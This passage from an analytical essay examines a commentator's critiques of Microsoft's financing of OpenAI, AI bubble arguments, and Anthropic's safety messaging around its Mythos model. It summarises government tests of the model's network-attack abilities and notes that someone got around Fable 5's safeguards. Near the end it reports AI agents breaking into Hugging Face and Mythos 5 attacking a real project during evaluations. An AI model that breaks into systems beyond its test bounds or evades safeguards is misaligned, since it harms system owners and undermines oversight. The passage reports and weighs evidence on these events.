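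He conflated two agreements. Under the October terms that Usvyatsky and McKenna listed, OpenAI could develop some products jointly with third parties, but any that used its API (the connection through which outside software uses its models) remained exclusive to Azure. The revenue share was to continue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The looser terms must come from a later revision, made before Malik's essay of 1 May 2026.

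The restructuring that gave Microsoft its gain also tied OpenAI more closely to it as a customer. Microsoft then grew more dependent on OpenAI, which brought it $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, up from 7% for the previous fiscal year. Bishop (2026) noted in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

### Lucent and vendor financing

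The loop reminded Malik of the telecom boom. In the late 1990s Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent new local phone companies the money to buy its products, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent recorded the loans as assets and the orders as revenue, and its earnings looked excellent until the customers ran out of money. By 2001 it had written off billions, and its shares eventually fell from $84 to under $1.

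Malik twice wrote, "I know it is not the same." He conceded that Microsoft held shares rather than loans, that its customer was an AI lab rather than a small phone company, and that it sold computing time rather than switches. He kept the comparison because in both cases a company funds a customer and also profits from the customer's purchases.

These differences favour Microsoft. A lender has to take a loss when a borrower misses payments, while a shareholder can wait. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could rent the same chips to someone else while they were still worth using. It also had $155 billion of operating income in fiscal 2026 to absorb a write-off. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills, equal to about three months of OpenAI's purchases. This debt, which Microsoft disclosed only after Malik's death, is the item that most closely resembles Lucent's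 loans.

### Could OpenAI pay its bills?

Four days before Malik's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and that ChatGPT had stalled at around 900 million weekly users. Friar had reportedly told colleagues she worried about paying for future computing contracts. She and Altman called the report "ridiculous", but shares in Oracle, SoftBank and the data-center company CoreWeave fell 5% to 10%. Malik was sure that somebody had leaked Friar's remarks to slow or stop the stock-market listing, though he had no evidence beyond his sense of how leaks work.

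Malik took his starkest figures from Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a research firm. OpenAI owed Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon more than $1.15 trillion for computing and had annualized revenue of about $25 billion. Malik called this forty to one, but it is 46 to one. Like his ratio for OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of announced commitments, it overstates the yearly burden. Spread evenly over eight years, the payments would be about $144 billion a year, nearly six times revenue. That is still alarming, but a fast-growing company might close the gap. Estimates of the total also vary widely. The Information reported in July that OpenAI had chip and data-center commitments of just over $665 billion.

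Even with smaller commitments, OpenAI's underlying business was weak. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. They estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on computing to serve users. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before launch. Rivals caught up too quickly for the model to earn back its cost, so Malik's point about short-lived chips applies even more strongly to the models that run on them. The researchers did not think such losses were necessarily alarming. Uber lost money for fourteen years before it made a profit, but a company in that position depends on investors willing to wait.

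### Thompson's case for the boom

Ben Thompson, who had interviewed Malik in 2024, had already written in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* that AI was a bubble that would almost certainly end in bankruptcies, but that it could still do good. He drew on the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that investors in a mania fund infrastructure that cautious investors would not, and that later businesses use it cheaply after the crash. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber had added that a bubble leads many people to bet on the same future at once, so each one's work makes the others' less risky. The dot-com years produced the browser technology and cheap server designs that software ran on for the next two decades.

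Thompson had conceded, before Malik raised the objection, that chips wear out and go out of date, so they leave less behind than fiber did. He put his hopes in chip factories and power plants, which last much longer. Companies were already short of electricity, and if speculators went bankrupt building new power plants, everyone else could still use them. This only partly answers Malik, because just a third of Microsoft's capital spending was going into long-lived assets.

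By the spring of 2026, Thompson no longer believed there was an AI bubble because he found AI agents so compelling, as he wrote in "Agents Over Bubbles", which he summarized on Stratechery's *Claude* page. One person can direct many agents, and each uses far more computing than a chat does, so demand for computing can soar without many new users. Companies also have a reason to pay for agents, which can take over work that now needs layers of staff. On the day Malik's capex essay appeared, Thompson read Amazon's results as a sign that its bet on designing its own AI chips was paying off.

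The two men were mostly arguing about different things. Thompson was writing about demand for computing, and Malik about who was paying for it. Malik granted that the spending "may be the right call". They would disagree only if the demand came mainly from labs spending investors' money, and later accounts give some evidence on whether it did.

### After OpenAI delayed its listing

Malik's essay ends with a testable forecast about OpenAI's next funding round. PitchBook expected the company's listing to slip from late 2026 to the second half of 2027, and Malik had "no doubt" that a delay would bring a new round. He expected the cycle to continue if investors paid more than the valuation implied by the October 2025 restructuring, and the gains to reverse if they paid the same or less.

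*OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that in late September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and that OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On 6 November investors put in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Friar confirmed that the valuation was nearly 50% higher than in March, as *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported.

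By Malik's test, the cycle continued, but the test was easy to pass. Microsoft's 27% stake, valued at $135 billion, implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. OpenAI had already raised money at a valuation of $852 billion a month before Malik wrote, so it could have lost 40% of that value and still passed. He was also wrong that a flat or lower price would necessarily reverse Microsoft's gains. In the AI lab example above, each share has $2.50 of net assets behind it after the sale, so the investor would still record a gain if the lab next sold shares at $5, half the earlier price.

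The amount raised is a better guide to OpenAI's position than the valuation. The $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company and would not have covered the previous quarter's operating loss of $13.5 billion. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that by early December OpenAI was struggling to reach even a reduced fundraising target of $20 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, double the figure Malik had used but no higher than two months before and 20% below plan.

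OpenAI earned less revenue than the annualized figure suggests. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI that quarter, so OpenAI's bill from one supplier was about as large as its total sales, and investors had to cover most of its other costs. This is stronger evidence for Malik's worry than anything he had in May.

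Anthropic offers a different test because it sold shares to the public. On 19 November it raised $81 billion at $83 a share, the largest listing ever, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors bought the shares despite obligations much like OpenAI's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure and earned $33.2 billion in nine months. But its revenue was growing far faster than OpenAI's, with third-quarter sales about twelve times those of a year earlier.

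The listing also changed the basis for the gains that Alphabet and Amazon had booked. In the spring, those gains depended on prices that a few private investors had agreed with Anthropic. Now the shares trade publicly, and a fall in their price can cut the two companies' reported profits as quickly as the earlier funding rounds raised them.

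## His view of AI risk and of Anthropic's safety message

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), Malik argued that such warnings helped the company sell itself. He published the essay on 7 June, seventeen days before he died. Investors bought Anthropic's shares that November despite Amodei's warnings.

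Malik thought AI could do harm, but he wrote more about how companies talked about the danger than about the danger itself. In April 2026 he wrote that no one could deny the gravity of letting machines make decisions, write code and run on their own, and added, "Certainly not me." He published four posts that touched on the subject from April to June 2026. He did not use them to examine research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), explain how people might lose control of such systems, or propose any regulation.

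### Human and machine error

Malik (2026) came closest to a technical safety argument on 14 April, when he asked why people put up with failures blamed on human mistakes but react so strongly when a machine is at fault. Anthropic had recently exposed unreleased files and then accidentally published 512,000 lines of its internal code. Attackers had also compromised Axios, a programming library, through a maintainer's account. The explanation each time was human error, which Malik concluded was a more immediate danger than AI.

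Part of his answer was psychological. He cited research suggesting that people expect machines to work perfectly, and can feel for a tired engineer but not for a misconfigured program. He also argued that a person's mistake usually stays in one place, while a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it in every codebase it works on. Commercial aviation had needed decades of documented accidents to become safe, and companies were only in their second year of using AI-written code on an industrial scale. That short history is a sound reason for caution, but it also undercuts his conclusion, because a long record of human failures cannot show that a technology with almost no record is less dangerous.

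Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, specialize in resilience engineering, the study of how complex systems fail and recover. They told Malik that his premise was wrong and that the research he cited undermined it. As Malik understood Nash, organizations don't forgive human error but blame an operator to close the investigation, without fixing the fault in the system. A reader who had investigated mining accidents said that "Worker put an arm in the machine" was never an acceptable finding. Investigators had to ask whether the guard was missing and, if so, whether people had removed it because it made the job too difficult.

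In *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?*, Malik (2026) admitted on 30 April that he lacked expertise in some of these topics and was revising his thinking. He did not withdraw the post, and wrote that his original premise "still feels real and relevant" as a philosophical point. But the correction removes much of his support for ranking human error above AI. If "human error" often means only that somebody stopped investigating, a list of outages blamed on people is weak evidence of what caused them.

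### "Eat Your Words"

In April 2026 a Molotov cocktail hit the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and bullets were fired at the house. Altman called for calmer language about AI. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster. In "Eat Your Words", dated 16 April, Malik agreed with Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker that Altman was himself at fault. Malik wrote that Altman could not spend years describing his product as a threat to human existence and then expect everyone to calm down at once. In 2023 Altman had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it too.

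Malik thought the AI industry was caught in a loop in which fear justified the funding, the funding paid for the next model, and the model justified more fear. He compared this to the electric scooter boom. Between 2017 and 2019, investors put about $5 billion into scooter companies that promised to end car culture. Most of those companies had since collapsed or shrunk, though the scooters were still on the sidewalks. He considered AI far more consequential than scooters, but he wanted AI companies to describe what their products did and let people judge the stakes.

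Malik guessed that without the apocalyptic language, OpenAI would be a very good software product worth "a few billion dollars" instead of $850 billion. His guess is much too low for a company with annualized revenue of about $25 billion that spring. He also gave no evidence of the attackers' motives, so he did not establish that Altman's words had led to the violence.

A dilemma he took from Chayka is a stronger argument. If AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, unelected people are leading everyone towards a catastrophe. If it isn't, the economy faces a reckoning when AI falls short of the hype. The industry looks bad either way, so a critic can make this argument without knowing which is true.

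Malik also complained that people in technology discussed thousands of vanishing jobs as if they were reading a white paper, with no idea what the losses would mean for the workers and the places they lived. He did not estimate the losses or propose a policy to deal with them.

Malik found Amodei as troubling as Altman. He wrote that Amodei worried in public about models too dangerous to release, then released them, then used that worry to raise more money. In early May, Malik wrote that Anthropic was turning into "the boy who cried wolf".

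### The argument about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into software for general release. Malik built his June essay on the name. He wrote that the ancient Greeks distinguished *logos*, a reasoned claim that anyone can question, from *mythos*, a story that a community accepts without verifying it because it makes sense of the world. He argued that by choosing that word, Anthropic was telling people to accept its claims about the model without asking for tests or benchmarks.

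He supported this with things that Anthropic and Amodei had said and done, and gave each a motive:

| What Malik reported | What he inferred |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limited the model to selected organizations, citing cybersecurity | Secrecy made the model seem important and divided the trusted from everyone else |
| Amodei called AI a "rite of passage" for the species | He was speaking as a myth-maker, not as a scientist |
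| Amodei told *60 Minutes* that no one had elected him to make such decisions | Confessing made him look honest, so people would check his other claims less |
| Amodei visited the White House and the Pope | The visits lent him political and moral authority |

Malik thought all of this served a "trillion-dollar story". He had written in another post that he could not tell whether Anthropic's financial numbers were real until it filed them with the regulator. He added that Anthropic was smaller than Google and less famous than OpenAI, so it gained from a moral ranking that put the careful company first. He compared Amodei to the emperor Augustus, who had Virgil's *Aeneid* published against the dying poet's wishes because the poem made his rule seem destined.

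The left-hand column is mostly public record, but the right-hand column is Malik's interpretation. He did not name any insiders or quote any internal documents. He borrowed two of his main terms, "controlled revelation" and "manufactured credibility", from unnamed "behavioral experts", so readers had to take them on trust, as he accused Anthropic of asking people to do.

His account of Anthropic's confessions is also very hard to disprove, because it makes a company look dishonest whether it hides the dangers of its products or admits them. He wrote that companies normally hide such dangers, and he treated Anthropic's openness about them as a subtler kind of manipulation.

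### Where the names came from

In a comment on the essay, a reader suggested that Mythos was simply the next size up from Anthropic's existing models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Those names run from a three-line poem to a major work, so a mythos, or whole body of stories, would fit. Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a related model called Fable 5, also a literary name.

Anthropic had explained the name in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the restricted release. It traced "Mythos" to the Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" and described it as the stories through which civilizations made sense of the world. Malik therefore had the etymology right, but in the footnote Anthropic did not ask anyone to suspend judgment.

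He was half right about "Glasswing", the name of a butterfly with transparent wings. He wrote that it made an opaque project sound open, and Anthropic did say the wings stood for the transparency it was advocating. But the first meaning Anthropic gave was that the wings let the butterfly hide in plain sight, as flaws do in software that many people have already inspected.

### What outsiders could check

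Malik's most testable statement was that proof of the model's importance did "not exist in a form that would survive scrutiny". He did not mention Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 245-page report on the model's abilities and risks published on the day of the announcement.

Some of the evidence was public. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. It also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws.

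Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that it could not yet safely describe. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single letter changes the code. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can therefore confirm that it had written them down in April. The method can't show how serious a flaw is or how much help the model had in finding it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed a second simulation, modelled on industrial control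 systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought the results backed up Anthropic's claims. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

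All of this was available before Malik wrote. He was right that ordinary readers could not try the model and that Anthropic decided who could, but wrong to suggest that the claims about hacking had to be taken on faith.

His complaint fits some of Anthropic's reassurances better than its warnings. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but acknowledged that this involved judgment calls because the model was too capable for many of its most objective tests. It also reported that its models had begun improving faster, and considered whether AI was speeding up AI research. After interviewing the people involved, it decided that human researchers had made the advances. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were confidential. It gave outside reviewers more information,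 but the public could not check the claim.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was one of two other critics who shared Malik's suspicion but argued from test results. The day after the announcement, he objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the tests were run with sandboxing switched off. Sandboxing confines a program so that a break-in can't spread. He added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He still thought the demonstration showed that regulation and technical defences needed to improve.

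The computer scientist Cal Newport made a longer case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that a 2024 study had found GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the vulnerabilities it was given, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a standard cybersecurity benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he called solid incremental progress. The gain can look more dramatic when measured by failures, because Mythos failed 16.9% of the tasks, about half of Opus 4.6's 33.4%.

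Newport's other main evidence was an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader objected that the experimenters had given the models the faulty code, often with hints, while Mythos had to find such code among thousands of possibilities. The experiment therefore showed that small models could recognize a flaw, but not that they could find one unaided. The reader also noticed that Newport had cited the experiment twice, as if it were two separate findings.

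The objection about sandboxing is stronger, and Anthropic's own report supports it. Anthropic said that it had tested attacks on Firefox with the browser's sandbox and other defences removed, and that almost every successful attack relied on the same two flaws. Mythos still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws. On this evidence, the model was a real advance over its predecessors but not yet a proven threat to well-defended systems. Marcus and Newport could dispute the size of the advance because Anthropic had published sufficiently specific claims, which is hard to reconcile with Malik's view that the company wanted nobody to check them.

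### The public release

Anthropic's conduct in June gave its critics better grounds for criticism. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's first partners, roughly 50 organizations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organizations to join. It also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the new model had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, while a less restricted version, Mythos 5, went only to approved users.

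The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for weaker ones than it had described. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a routine of "scare, hype, release". He traced it to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote that announcement.

Somebody soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It protested that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities could threaten national security, but it now argued that the government had overreacted.

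Ben Thompson addressed that apparent contradiction in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He did not name Malik, but he answered the kind of argument Malik had made. Thompson sympathized with those who called the warnings marketing, but he found Fable very impressive and could accept that Anthropic's caution had been justified. He then wrote that, as a business, Anthropic had to get closer to its customers, or cheaper models would replace it. It also needed data on how people used its products and wanted to keep rivals from building the most advanced models.

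Anthropic had given safety reasons for steps that met these needs. It began keeping all Fable users' data for 30 days, including data it had promised business customers it would not keep, saying this would help it catch people evading the safeguards. It also planned to secretly make Fable less useful to anyone building a competing model. After criticism, it chose instead to pass their requests openly to an older model.

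Malik thought such behaviour was calculated. Thompson thought Anthropic sincerely believed its reasons, and called their fit with its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". This sincerity did not reassure him, because he feared that people convinced of their own good intentions would excuse almost anything they did. He also feared that Anthropic believed only it should control the most powerful AI.

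Amodei's record fits Thompson's account somewhat better. He helped write the GPT-2 warning before Anthropic existed, so the company's valuation can't explain where his concern began, though it may explain how he used it later. The "rite of passage" line comes from his January essay on AI's dangers, which Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's proposed remedies mattered more than its warnings, but Malik did not discuss the remedies. He argued that attention from the president made regulation feel like interference. Yet that June Amodei proposed giving the government power to "block or deter deployment" of models it judged too risky, as The New Republic reported in an article otherwise sceptical of his motives.

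### Motive and truth

Even if Malik was right about the motive, the warning could still be true. In "Eat Your Words" he admired a line by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who had called Anthropic an arsonist selling fire extinguishers. The comparison implies that the company profits from a danger it helped to create, and therefore that the danger is real.

A commercial motive does reduce how much people can learn from the warning alone. If Anthropic would have issued the same warning about a harmless model, the warning should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, and people have to look at other evidence, which existed for hacking. Malik had a stronger case against Amodei's broadest statements, such as the claim that AI will test who we are as a species, because evaluators cannot check that with an experiment.

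In July 2026, after Malik's death, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The same month, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK government test. Investigators could examine what the models had done, so people can check at least some warnings about dangerous behaviour against events. Anthropic said in a later system card that disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain.
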